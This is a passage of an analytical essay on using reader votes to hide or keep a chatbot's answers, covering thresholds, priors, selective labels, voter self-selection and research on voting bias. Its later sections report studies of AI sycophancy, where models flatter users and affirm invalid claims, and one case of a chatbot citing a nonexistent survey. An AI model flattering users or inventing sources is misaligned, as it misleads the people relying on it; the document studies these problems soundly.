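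The operator can combine votes on all the answers to a cluster of similar questions, such as "Why would an AI resist being switched off?" and its paraphrases. Cui and colleagues built a system that shares evidence this way and uses the record of all clusters when one cluster has too little evidence. In tests on three sets of queries, it reused 40% more answers than vCache while keeping wrong answers within the set limit.

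Their clusters are narrow, however, because a question joins one only after a check shows that the stored answer is correct for it. A developer who groups questions by similar wording alone could put "Can we switch off an advanced AI?" together with "Can an advanced AI stop us switching it off?", although "yes" means opposite things in the two answers. If the chatbot writes a new answer each time, one careless answer can also lower the score of several good ones.

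Old evidence can also be misleading. Cui and colleagues tested a system that set its similarity threshold on the first 10% of queries and never changed it. When later queries covered different subjects, the system gave wrong answers to 11% to 13% of all queries, although the limit was 1%.

Votes can be pooled by cited source, so that a vote on an answer counts towards the score of every paper it cites. This collects votes faster and could help the operator clean up the source library. But if an answer cites five papers and misquotes one, a downvote counts against all five, and even the misquoted paper may be sound. Papers on contentious questions will also score worse than papers on dull ones.

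Pooling all the votes on one version of the chatbot, as in an A/B test, gives the largest sample, but it can't show which answers to hide. A version with 80% approval overall may do badly on a subject few people ask about, and a new version with a higher average may do even worse on that subject.

An operator can combine these levels by using the model version's record as the prior for a cluster, and the cluster's record as the prior for a stored answer. Each answer's estimate then starts from this broader evidence and depends more on the answer's own votes as they accumulate.

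### Repairs and what they cost

**A minimum number of votes** is the easiest change, but it can have little effect. Suppose the software ignores the −3 threshold until an answer has ten votes, then checks the score after every vote. For an answer with 60% approval, the chance of removal falls only from 30% to 24%, because the score can still drop to −3 at any later point. Checking only once, at exactly ten votes, reduces the chance to about 5%, but it also removes only 38% of answers with 40% approval. Ten votes would also take about 1,700 readings at the Google rate, or 300 at the rate MDN recorded, and every bad answer would stay public until then.

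**An interval bound** replaces the net score with a rule such as "hide the answer only if the upper end of its Wilson interval is below 50%". Miller's ranking formula uses the lower end, which suits a list of the best items because it keeps items with few votes out of the top places. But a rule that hid every answer with a lower end below 50% would remove one with three upvotes and no downvotes, because its lower end is 44%.

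Using the upper end protects good answers but makes removing mediocre ones slow. An answer with 20% approval has an average score low enough for removal after about 11 votes, while one with 40% approval needs about 96. The 95% figure applies only to a single check at a fixed number of votes. If the software checks after every vote, mistakes become more common, and with unlimited voting it would eventually hide any answer that exactly half of voters approve.

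**A prior** can be used from the first vote, without a fixed minimum number of votes. The drawback is that good votes on other answers raise the estimate for a bad one. With Beta(8,2), it takes seven straight downvotes to bring the estimate below 50%, even if the answer is dangerously wrong and the first voter explained why. The prior can also become outdated when the operator changes the model or its source library. Separate priors for each subject would be more accurate, but each needs enough votes of its own.

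**Demotion** moves a poorly rated answer down the page, collapses it or adds a warning. Readers can still find the answer and vote on it, so demoting a good answer by mistake does less damage than removing it. But readers can still see and believe a wrong answer, and a chatbot that shows one reply at a time has no lower position for a demoted answer.

Ranking also works badly when most scores are equal. *Does the hiding mechanism for Stack Overflow comments work well?* (2019) examined a system that showed the five highest-ranked comments under an answer and hid the rest. Of about 4.4 million hidden comments, 92.9% had the same score as a visible comment and were hidden because they were posted later. A chatbot that ranks answers with very few votes would need a better way to break ties, such as a random order that changes between visits.

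### When hiding early is right

All of these repairs leave bad answers up for longer, which is a poor trade if one of them could seriously hurt someone. Whether to hide an answer depends on the chance that it is bad and on the cost of each mistake. Let b be the chance that the answer is bad, H the harm from leaving a bad answer up, and L the loss from hiding a good one. Hiding has the lower expected cost when

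b × H > (1 − b) × L

which is the same as b > L/(L + H). If the two mistakes are equally costly, the operator should hide an answer once it is more likely bad than good. If leaving a bad answer up is 30 times as costly, a 3.2% chance that it is bad is enough.

Take an invented chatbot that answers questions about laboratory safety. Of its answers, 2% are wrong. Voters downvote 60% of the time when an answer is wrong and 20% of the time when it is right. Hiding a right answer costs 1 unit. A wrong answer about where to find a form also costs 1 unit if it stays up, but a wrong answer about which chemicals to store together costs 30. The table assumes, for simplicity, that both subjects have the same error rate:

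| Downvotes in a row | Chance the answer is wrong | Expected cost of hiding it | Cost of leaving it up: forms | Cost of leaving it up: chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 6% | 0.94 | 0.06 | 1.73 |
| 2 | 16% | 0.84 | 0.16 | 4.66 |
| 3 | 36% | 0.64 | 0.36 | 10.66 |
| 4 | 62% | 0.38 | 0.62 | 18.69 |

The operator should hide the answer about chemicals after one downvote, although it is still 94% likely to be right. The answer about forms should stay up until it has four downvotes. A single threshold for the whole chatbot would hide the chemicals answer too late or the forms answer too soon.

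Researchers who pay people to sort items face the same choice. *Crowdsourcing Paper Screening in Systematic Literature Reviews* (2017) sets the number of votes needed to exclude a paper by comparing how bad it is to wrongly exclude one with how bad it is to wrongly include one. In *CrowdScreen*, Parameswaran, Garcia-Molina and colleagues designed rules that use the yes and no votes so far to decide whether to accept an item, reject it or ask another person. They mostly limit the average error across a collection, because this takes fewer votes than limiting the error for each item. They suggest that limiting it for each item may be better when errors would be disastrous, as in screening patients for a disease.

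Hiding answers early does much less harm if the operator can ask another person to check them, which an ordinary display threshold doesn't allow. The operator can hide an answer after one downvote, send it to someone who knows the subject, and restore it the same day if it is right. But this takes up the reviewer's time. If 1,000 of the laboratory chatbot's answers each received one vote, the reviewer would have to read 208 downvoted answers to find 12 that were wrong, and another 8 wrong answers would stay up because their only vote was an upvote.

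## Who votes, and what is lost once an answer is hidden

A display threshold can hide a good answer even without bad luck if dissatisfied readers vote more often than satisfied ones. Suppose 1,000 people read an answer and 900 of them are satisfied. Most satisfied readers take what they need and leave, so only 1% of them vote, which gives 9 upvotes. Of the 100 dissatisfied readers, 20% vote, which gives 20 downvotes. The net score is −11, even though 90% of readers were satisfied.

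Waiting for more votes doesn't help. With 10,000 readers, the expected result is 90 upvotes and 200 downvotes, which is the same 31% approval with more apparent certainty. A confidence interval doesn't help either, because it covers only the uncertainty from having few votes. For 9 upvotes and 20 downvotes, the upper end of the Wilson interval is 49%, so this answer would be hidden even under a cautious rule that hides answers only when the whole interval is below 50%.

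The distortion depends on how much more often one group votes than the other:

upvotes / downvotes = (satisfied readers / dissatisfied readers) × (voting rate of the satisfied / voting rate of the dissatisfied)

Here that is 9 × 1/20, or 0.45. At these voting rates, an answer has to satisfy more than 95% of its readers to keep its score above zero.

### Correcting for who votes

Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing each response by the chance of getting it, a method called inverse probability weighting. A satisfied reader has a 1% chance of voting, so each upvote stands for 1/0.01 = 100 satisfied readers. A dissatisfied reader has a 20% chance, so each downvote stands for 1/0.20 = 5 dissatisfied readers. The 9 upvotes then represent 900 readers and the 20 downvotes represent 100, which brings approval back to 90%.

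The operator rarely knows those chances. The chatbot's logs record the number of readers, upvotes and downvotes, but not what the 971 readers who didn't vote thought. The same counts would also fit an answer with 45% approval, if 2% of the 450 satisfied readers and 3.6% of the 550 dissatisfied readers voted.

Surveying a random sample of readers can show how many found an answer helpful, even if few of them vote. If 1,000 people read an answer that gets 9 upvotes and 20 downvotes, the software can ask 100 of them, chosen at random, whether it helped. If 90 say yes, approval is about 90%, give or take 6 points. The operator can then estimate that about 900 readers were satisfied, of whom 1% upvoted, and about 100 were dissatisfied, of whom 20% downvoted. The survey already measures approval of this answer, so these voting rates are useful mainly for weighting votes on answers that have no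 survey. That works only if readers of those answers vote at similar rates, which is doubtful if one answer defines a term and another discusses human extinction.

The people in the sample also have to reply. If 90% of users are satisfied but only 30% of them respond, compared with 90% of the dissatisfied, the survey will show 75% approval. High response rates are possible when feedback is part of the job. In the clinical genomics trial described in *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent*, every participant sent at least two responses for every three conversations. But those participants had agreed to take part in a study, unlike visitors to a public chatbot.

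### What is known about the people who rate

Ratings are scarce even where users know the subject well. *chATLAS* (Egan, Elliot and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot for the roughly 6,000 members of ATLAS, a particle-physics experiment at CERN. The chatbot uses more than 30,000 internal documents to answer questions, and its developers call the feedback from everyday use sparse. Ratings are also scarce for a Meta chatbot, where users reacted to about 0.1% of replies, and for Community Notes, where many of the notes that users propose for posts on X never get enough ratings.

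*Ai2 Scholar QA* (2025) covers a research assistant that writes long reports on scientific literature. In nine weeks, 8,219 visitors asked roughly 30,200 questions and gave 2,433 thumbs ratings, or about 8 for every 100 questions. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) covers a later deployment of the same tool together with a paper finder, in which fewer than 2% of reports received a thumbs rating.

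In the nine-week trial, 85% of thumbs ratings were positive, so satisfied users cast most of the votes, unlike in the invented example. But we can't infer from this what share of all users were satisfied. That share would be about 94% if dissatisfied users were three times as likely to rate as satisfied users, and about 65% if the reverse were true.

Less is known about who these people are. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, most of whom had given feedback through its interface. More than three-quarters were aged 18 to 34, and 63% were men. Daily users were somewhat more likely than others to have given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Of the roughly 400 who reported how often they gave these ratings, 53% said they did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT. If that is accurate, a small group of habitual raters may supply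 a large share of all votes. But Cooper and Zafiroglu recruited partly through their own social media accounts and through forums for active users, and they warn that the sample doesn't represent ChatGPT users in general.

Some dissatisfied users leave instead of voting. In the 2026 study of research tools, only 10% of first-time users who ran into an error came back, compared with 53% of those whose first attempt worked. Later votes therefore come disproportionately from people who had a good start.

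More people show whether they are satisfied in their next message than by rating an answer, but they are self-selected too. Nam and colleagues used an LLM to classify the sentiment of follow-up messages to Google's coding assistant. It found positive or negative sentiment in about 8% of exchanges, more than 13 times the share that users rated. Negative messages outnumbered positive ones by about seven to one. Programmers have more reason to write again when their code still fails than when it works.

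Another option is to measure success without users' opinions. *Working with AI* (2025), a study of Microsoft's Copilot, used thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes to compare how well the chatbot did on different kinds of work. Because people who do some kinds of work may be harsher critics than others, the researchers also used an LLM to judge whether each conversation had completed the user's task. This removes the voters' self-selection, but the result depends on the LLM's judgement.

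### A rating scale that depended on the audience

The makers of one AI-safety chatbot ran into this problem in October 2025. *We've automated x-risk-pilling people* (MikhailSamin, 2025) presented the chatbot, which is meant to convince ordinary people that advanced AI could kill everyone ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). The post appeared on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members already worry about AI. After each reply, the chatbot asks how helpful the reply was, on a scale from "Not at all" to "Completely changed my mind". The first 24 ratings had a median of 5 and an average of 4.46 out of 10.

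One person who gave a zero explained that they had already been convinced. The zero is a sensible answer to the question on the scale, but it isn't a complaint about the reply. With so few ratings, removing it would raise the average to about 4.65.

In the comments, MikhailSamin's main concern was selection effects, since people who rate replies might not be typical of the chatbot's users. The average rating fell after the post went up on the EA Forum. Among people who came through the project's advertisements, the median was the same but the average was noticeably higher. A comment on the LessWrong version of *We’ve automated x-risk-pilling people* attributes most of the zeros to effective altruists and people who were already convinced. The average therefore depended partly on where the link appeared, so a display threshold based on it could hide a persuasive reply because the wrong audience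 had rated it.

Another commenter on LessWrong suggested a way to measure persuasion that avoids both problems. The developers could pay about 300 people to use the chatbot and ask them, before and after, to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a century. Everyone would answer, and the developers could identify those who already feared AI from their first answers. The result would still measure persuasion and not accuracy, since an invented figure can change someone's mind as well as a real one. One EA Forum member reported that the chatbot had cited a survey figure that didn't exist and linked to dead pages.

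### Why a wrong removal doesn't correct itself

Once an answer is hidden, readers can't vote to restore it, though they can still downvote a bad answer that remains visible. People who downvoted a good answer may also be unable to change their votes. Cooper and Zafiroglu note that ChatGPT's interface didn't let users change their feedback after sending it, even if they later learned that they had been wrong.

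Helmbold, Littlestone and Long introduced a mathematical model of this one-sided feedback in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (1992). A learner receives apples one at a time and has to taste or discard each. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes, but the learner finds out whether an apple was good only by tasting it. For a chatbot, tasting means showing an answer and discarding means hiding it.

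Suppose that software which always learned the truth would wrongly show at most A bad answers and wrongly hide at most B good ones before it had learned the right rule. With one-sided feedback, it has to show some of the answers it would rather hide, or it will never find out about the good ones. Let p be the chance that it shows such an answer anyway, and T the total number of answers. The expected number of mistakes is then at most

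A + pT + B/p

The term pT covers bad answers shown as tests. The term B/p arises because the software detects that it has wrongly hidden an answer only with chance p, so it makes the mistake 1/p times on average before it corrects its rule. The sum is smallest when p = √(B/T), which gives A + 2√(TB). Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, credit this limit to Helmbold, Littlestone and Long.

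With A = 10, B = 4 and 10,000 answers, the best p is 2%. The limit is then 410 mistakes, compared with 14 if the software always learned the truth. With a million answers, the best p falls to 0.2% and the limit to 0.4% of the total. Software that never shows a rejected answer has no such guarantee and can go on hiding the same kind of good answer forever. An operator should therefore show a few rejected answers at random, and can do so less often as the library grows.

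Whether a chatbot shows or hides answers by default also matters. Raman and colleagues compare a collection that has exactly one bad item with a collection that has exactly one good item. A learner that accepts everything finds the one bad item after a single mistake, but to find the one good item it has to keep testing items that are nearly all bad. A chatbot whose answers are mostly good can therefore learn with few mistakes by showing each answer unless there is evidence against it.

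The basic model assumes that showing an answer once reveals the truth about it. But a chatbot may have to show an answer a hundred times to get one vote, and that vote may be wrong. Raman and colleagues proved that a learner can cope with noisy feedback, because its mistakes beyond those of the best available rule grow only slightly faster than √T. However, they count a mistake whenever the learner disagrees with the feedback, so if voters consistently dislike a correct answer, a learner that hides it scores well.

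The exceptions don't have to be random. In *Deterministic Apple Tasting*, Chase and Mehalel (2024) found a method without randomness that succeeds whenever a randomised one can, provided the feedback has no errors. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) studies learners that choose which item to judge next, as an operator with a list of hidden answers could. For a chatbot, though, random choice helps because the operator knows each answer's chance of being shown and can use that chance to weight the votes.

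### What the logs can't show about a threshold

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar gap in court records. A judge decides whether to release a defendant on bail, and only a released defendant can fail to turn up for trial. If a program would have released someone the judge jailed, the records can't show whether releasing them would have been a mistake.

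The same problem makes it easier to test a stricter display threshold than a more lenient one. If the current threshold is −3, the operator can check what −2 would have done, because answers that fell to −2 stayed up and kept collecting votes. The operator can't check −5, because every answer that reached −3 was hidden and stopped collecting votes. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes running into this problem at a lender, where repayment records showed what would have happened if the company had refused more loans, but not if it had approved more.

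A randomised trial solves part of this. D’Amour explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues, which shows that such a trial can measure the difference between two decision systems even when each hides some outcomes. Suppose an operator assigns 1,000 answers at random to a threshold of −3 and another 1,000 to −5, and experts later check every answer that is still visible:

| Threshold | Still visible | Bad answers among them | Good answers among them |
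|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 900 | 40 | 860 |
| −5 | 950 | 45 | 905 |

Random assignment gave both groups about the same number of good answers to start with. The more lenient threshold therefore kept about 45 more good answers visible, along with 5 more bad ones, and nobody had to read a hidden answer to find this out. It is the better choice unless leaving a bad answer up does more than nine times as much harm as hiding a good one. The trial can't show how many good answers would be hidden under both thresholds.

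How strictly to filter answers also depends on how much the operator has already learned. Wei (2021), in *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels*, found that in the simplest case the best policy is a threshold that becomes stricter as outcomes accumulate. The operator of a new chatbot should therefore be reluctant to hide answers, since every removal also loses information.

Inverse weighting can't fill this gap by itself. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that such methods assume every case has some chance of entering the data, which is rarely true under selective labels. A hidden answer has no chance of getting a vote, so calculating its weight would require dividing by zero.

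### Retraining on the answers that survive

The damage can spread when the operator retrains the chatbot on whatever the threshold has left. Take an invented chatbot with 1,000 correct answers, of which 800 are on routine questions and 200 on contested ones. Voters cause the software to hide 5% of the correct routine answers and 40% of the correct contested ones. The operator retrains on the rest, the new version writes answers in the same proportions as its training data, and voters judge those in the same way:

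| Correct answers left | Routine | Contested | Contested share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 800 | 200 | 20% |
| After one round | 760 | 120 | 14% |
| After two rounds | 722 | 72 | 9% |
| After three rounds | 686 | 43 | 6% |

Each round multiplies the ratio of contested to routine answers by 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63. The decline compounds only because each version's mix of subjects carries over to the next. If users kept asking contested questions at the same rate and every answer went into the pool, the contested share would drop to 14% and stay there.

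The operator's own tests could hide the loss. Suppose the chatbot gets 90% of routine questions right and 50% of contested ones. It would score 82% on a test with the original mix of questions and 86% on a test drawn from the answers left after two rounds, even though its accuracy on each kind of question hadn't changed.

If the operator knows the removal rates, it can give each surviving contested answer a weight of 1/0.60 and each routine one 1/0.95, which restores the original 20%. But this only makes the surviving contested answers count for more, so it can't restore an unpopular conclusion if voters have removed every correct answer that supported it.

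### Finding the good answers among the hidden ones

**Random re-showing** applies the lesson of apple tasting. Suppose a question comes up 1,000 times a month, and the software shows its hidden answer 5% of the time. The answer gets 50 readings a month, which would bring in fewer than two votes at the rate MDN recorded. If its score starts again from −3, an answer with 60% approval needs 15 votes on average to return to zero, which would take about nine months at MDN's rate and more than four years at Google's.

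Asking these readers directly whether the answer helped is faster. If half of them reply, the operator gets 25 opinions a month. The software should hide the old score so that it doesn't influence their replies. Because the operator set the 5% chance of showing the answer, it can weight each reply by 20 to estimate how all readers would have reacted. But the method exposes people to answers that may be wrong, so it is unsuitable for subjects where one bad answer could injure someone.

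An expert can check at any time whether a hidden answer is correct, as long as the chatbot's operator has stored it with its question, sources, votes and the version of the model that wrote it. A bank has no equivalent check, because it can never find out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. If the software has hidden 400 answers and an expert finds that 10 out of a random 50 are good, the 95% Wilson interval for the share of good answers is 11% to 33%, or roughly 45 to 130 good answers lost.

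The expert should also read a random sample of visible answers. An expert who reads only hidden answers can learn how many of them were good, but not how many bad answers the voters missed or what share of all good answers they removed. Doctors have long known a related problem, verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes in its work on heart disease. If only some patients get the definitive test, often because a doctor already suspects something, estimates of an earlier test's accuracy can be wrong.

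**Expert review of each removal** can also establish why an answer failed. *AskALCF* (2026) describes a support chatbot for supercomputer users whose interface lets experts judge answers and record their reasons. The system separates cases where the documentation was missing from cases where the search failed to find it. An automatic sorter assigned a type of failure to 1,295 of 2,174 exchanges and left another 309 undiagnosed. On 150 exchanges that experts also judged, its results matched theirs in 108 cases at first and in 123 after the developers improved it using expert feedback.

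A diagnosis like this lets the operator add the missing document or fix the faulty search, which could improve many answers at once. But *AskALCF* tested its repairs only offline, and some had harmful side effects that took an expert to judge.

**Appeals from cited authors** would bring in people who know the work and have a reason to check the answer. When the software hides an answer, it could notify the people whose papers and posts the answer cites, who otherwise wouldn't know it was hidden. On a site like AISafety.info, many of them belong to the same community and are easy to reach. Unlike a voter who hasn't read the paper, its author can quickly tell whether an answer misquotes it. But authors also benefit when a chatbot cites them favourably, and they are less likely to defend an accurate answer that criticises their work. An appeal should therefore send the answer to an independent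 expert instead of restoring it automatically.

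## What voters reward and what they punish

A good answer could get a low score even if every reader voted. Readers often see the score before they vote, and they like or dislike answers for reasons that have little to do with accuracy.

### Copying and correcting earlier votes

*Social influence bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) tested how people react to earlier votes on a news site where users rate one another's comments. Over five months, the researchers randomly assigned 101,281 new comments to get an immediate upvote, an immediate downvote or, as a control, no added vote, so the groups were about equally good to begin with.

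The next person to see a comment with a false upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it, and final ratings were 25% higher on average, according to MIT News. Readers didn't bring the score back down by downvoting more often. *Meta*, a LessWrong post about what the experiment meant for karma, quotes the paper on this point.

The false downvotes had no such lasting effect. Taylor (2013) explains in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that some people copied the downvote while others corrected it with an upvote, and the two reactions cancelled out in the long run.

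That site listed comments by time, so a downvoted comment stayed where readers could see it. Reddit ranks comments by votes and shows only the top 200 in a thread by default. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* reports a similar experiment there on 96,486 comments, in which a single false downvote lowered the final score by 37.4% on average, not counting the false vote itself. The paper suggests this was probably due to lost visibility, since one downvote in a large thread can push a comment out of the top 200. But the experiment didn't record where each comment appeared, so it couldn't test this explanation.

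The two sites also differed in that the one in the 2013 experiment let users add friends. Duncan Watts of Microsoft Research described the corrections as friends stepping in, and a chatbot has no friends on the site to do this for its answers. The Reddit average is also uncertain because a few very popular comments dominate it, while most comments get no votes.

Voters who upvote to correct a negative score can only help if they do so before the software hides the answer. If votes are independent, an answer that 60% of voters approve has a 30% chance of ever falling to −3. If 70% of voters upvote whenever the score is below zero, that chance falls to 19%. But if the software hides answers at −1, the chance of being hidden is 67% with or without correction, because the software hides the answer before anyone can react to a negative score.

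An operator could also hide the running score from readers until they have voted. This would stop readers from correcting earlier votes as well as from copying them, but it is probably worth doing. In the 2013 experiment, readers' corrections only brought ratings back to about where they would have been without the false downvote, and readers made no similar correction to false upvotes.

### What downvotes do to authors

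A downvote affects a model only if the developer trains on it, but it can change how people write. *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior* (Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec, 2014) studied this using 42 million comments and about 140 million votes from CNN, the political site Breitbart, the gaming site IGN and the Korean entertainment site Allkpop.

Bad writers get more downvotes, so the researchers had to separate the effect of the votes from the quality of the writing. They trained a model to predict a comment's share of upvotes from its text alone. Then they looked for pairs of comments that had almost the same predicted share and came from people with similar histories, but where voters liked one comment and disliked the other. They found 35,640 such pairs on CNN.

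Authors whose comments were badly received wrote worse in their next three comments, as measured by the text model, while those whose comments were well received showed no consistent change. Authors posted 30% more often after a bad reception and 20% more often after a good one, while those who got no feedback posted about 15% less often. In the week after a bad reception, a larger share of the votes authors cast on other people's comments were downvotes.

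The drop in quality was small, and the text model was a crude measure of it. A comment counted as badly received if it was in the bottom quarter of comments with at least ten votes, so on Breitbart even a comment with 95% upvotes would have qualified. People who argue under news stories may also react differently from specialists who write long posts.

A community chatbot depends on people continuing to write the posts it retrieves, and those writers may belong to the same forum as its voters. If the operator adds up votes for each cited source and publishes the totals, writers could see their work marked down because the chatbot misquoted it. It would be safer to keep the totals private and send writers only specific complaints that someone has checked.

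Votes on one comment also seemed to affect votes on the next. After a comment got a bad reception on CNN, its author's later comments in the same thread had an upvote share 48 percentage points lower than a model predicted from their text, though the researchers say a better model might reduce that gap. All of a chatbot's answers appear to come from the same author, so one poor answer could bring downvotes on good answers later in the conversation.

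### Popular code with security holes

Programmers can run the code in a Stack Overflow answer, which should make bad answers easier to spot than on most sites, but insecure code can run without errors. *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?* (Fischer, Wang and colleagues, 2019) checked 1,429 answers containing Java security code against a list of known flaws. It classed 785 as secure and 644 as insecure.

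The insecure answers had an average score of 14, compared with 5 for the secure ones. A few very popular answers can raise an average, so this difference doesn't show that voters generally preferred insecure code. When the researchers compared the two groups by the rank of their scores, they found no significant difference (p = 0.97).

Other signs of approval were no better at identifying secure answers. Askers had accepted 38% of the secure answers and 37% of the insecure ones. Users with at least 20,000 reputation points, whom the site calls trusted users, had written 208 of the answers, and 71 of those were insecure.

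Many of the insecure answers solved the problem the asker had noticed. For example, a program that connects to a server should check the certificate that proves the server's identity, and it reports an error if the check fails. One popular fix makes the program accept every certificate, which removes the error but also removes the protection against impostors. The researchers found 32 near-identical copies of this kind of code, and 25 of them had no warning in the answer or the comments.

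Age also explains some of the scores. Several answers from 2008 and 2009 recommended methods that researchers showed in 2011 and 2012 to be broken. The early voters couldn't have known about the flaws, but their upvotes stayed on the page. The same could happen to a chatbot in any fast-moving field if it stores answers for years. The operator could reduce the problem by having an expert review old answers and counting only the votes cast since the last review.

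A display threshold offers no protection here, since an answer with a score of 14 is far from removal. The study covered only Java code that appeared in more than one place on the site, so it can't show how well votes work for programming answers in general. For security, though, an operator would need an expert or an automatic checker to review popular answers as well as unpopular ones.

### When voters and independent judges agree

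Votes contain some information about quality. In the *WorldPM* tests, reward models trained on Stack Exchange votes picked correct answers more often than chance. Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec asked paid raters to judge 171 comments from the news sites as good or bad without seeing the votes or the author's name. The share of a comment's votes that were upvotes explained about 12% of the variation in the raters' judgements, a correlation of roughly 0.35.

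The evidence is more favourable for chatbot answers. Chatbot Arena is a site where visitors put a question to two models and vote for the better answer. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) used thousands of votes from the site and preferences from 58 experts on a separate set of questions. Strong LLM judges agreed with the human choices more than 80% of the time, about as often as the experts agreed with one another. This suggests that experts and the public often like the same answers, but only indirectly, because the two groups judged different questions. Both groups could also prefer the same wrong answer.

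### Agreement and flattery

Chatbot users often judge replies to their own opinions, which can reward sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) looked for this in human comparisons that Anthropic had collected to make models more helpful. They described each pair of answers by 23 features and estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Other things being equal, people were somewhat more likely to choose answers that matched the user's beliefs, but they were also more likely to choose truthful ones.

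The size of this effect depends heavily on whose votes they are. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, compared Anthropic's data with votes from Chatbot Arena and with Community Alignment, a collection of judgements from people in five countries. An LLM rated how strongly each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The researchers then took the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one and subtracted the share in which it was the less agreeable one. The table gives the result in percentage points:

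| Who voted | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid workers acting as the user (Anthropic) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Visitors to Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Annotators in Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The preference for agreement is weak overall, and much of it is harmless because a good answer should agree with a valid claim. But Chatbot Arena's visitors rewarded agreement most when the user's moral claim was invalid, and their preference for agreement rose from 7.8 points when the stakes were low to 16.3 when they were high. A public chatbot's voters are probably more like these visitors than like trained annotators, since they too judge answers to their own questions.

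The annotators in Community Alignment slightly preferred answers that didn't endorse invalid moral claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest the difference comes from who votes, which examples they see and what they're told to judge. The comparison can't separate these causes because all three changed at once.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 AI models with human advisers and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. It also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal dispute and the community votes on who was in the wrong. The community had decided against the poster in every case, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

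The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read either a flattering reply or a critical one. In the third, 800 participants discussed a dispute from their own lives with either a flattering chatbot or a critical one. Across the experiments, people rated the flattering replies 9–15% higher in quality. Those who used the flattering chatbot also trusted it more and were 13% more inclined to return to it.

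In the live conversations, however, the flattering advice made people about 25% more convinced they were in the right and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of it but didn't reduce its influence on them.

The experiments had no neutral reply for comparison, so some of the difference in ratings may reflect a dislike of criticism rather than a liking for flattery. This matters little for removal by downvote, because the critical reply scores lower either way. A model trained on such ratings may learn to flatter, a concern also raised about the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

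In the same study, votes by members of the Reddit forum served as the standard for good advice. Those members were judging a stranger's dispute and could easily say the stranger was wrong, while the participants were judging advice about themselves. Unlike private thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, a public tally includes votes from bystanders, who have less at stake. Bystanders' votes are likely to be more reliable than the user's own when an answer contains something unwelcome about the user's conduct or plans.

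### Refusals and admissions of ignorance

Voters punish an answer that withholds what they asked for, even when there is a good reason to withhold it. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) trained a classifier on 3,500 hand-labelled replies and used it to find refusals in nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. Pasch distinguished ethical refusals, where the model declined because a request seemed harmful or inappropriate, from technical refusals, where it lacked the ability or information to help.

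| Type of reply | Win rate overall | Win rate against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 36% | – |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 4% |

Voters penalized ethical refusals less when the request was clearly sensitive, for example because it involved something illegal. Refusals also did better when they were detailed and addressed the user's request. These factors didn't remove the penalty, however.

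The technical refusals are more relevant to most domain chatbots. A chatbot that answers from a library should tell the user when its sources don't cover the question. In Chatbot Arena, such replies usually lost to replies that attempted an answer. A voter who doesn't know the subject may prefer a confident, made-up answer to an admission that the chatbot doesn't know, and training on such votes would teach the model to guess.

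These votes may exaggerate how much a refusal bothers people in ordinary use, because voters see the refusal next to another model's attempt. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used the logs of 15 deployed models to estimate how a refusal affected whether the user wrote again. The method relied on the fact that a model may refuse one request and answer an almost identical one, partly by chance. The estimates were precise for 13 combinations of model and chat log. In seven, a refusal reduced the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

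Another message isn't always a good sign, though. In one case where refusals appeared to keep people talking, Kireyev traced the result to persistent users retrying the request. The study also covered only requests that a moderation tool had rated at least slightly risky, so it can't show how users react when a chatbot says its library has no answer.

Voters may judge a partial answer less harshly than a refusal. In a user study described in *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), outright refusals produced the most negative reactions, and replies that complied with part of the request produced the least negative. A domain chatbot could do something similar by stating what its sources support, saying which part of the question they don't answer, and linking to the closest relevant passage.

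### Which good answers are most at risk

Suppose someone asks an AI-safety chatbot whether a three-month course will get them a research job. "Probably not" may be the best answer, but a person who wanted a yes is likely to downvote it. Readers who ask when advanced AI will arrive are also likely to downvote a cautious answer, because they wanted a date and it gives them a list of uncertainties.

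When readers can't easily check an answer, they have to judge it by cues such as its tone or whether it matches what they already believe. In the experiments on personal advice, participants often described flattering models as "objective", "fair" or "honest", even when the models had only repeated the participants' own views. A correct answer that contradicts a common belief is at a disadvantage with such readers, unless it makes the evidence easy to follow.

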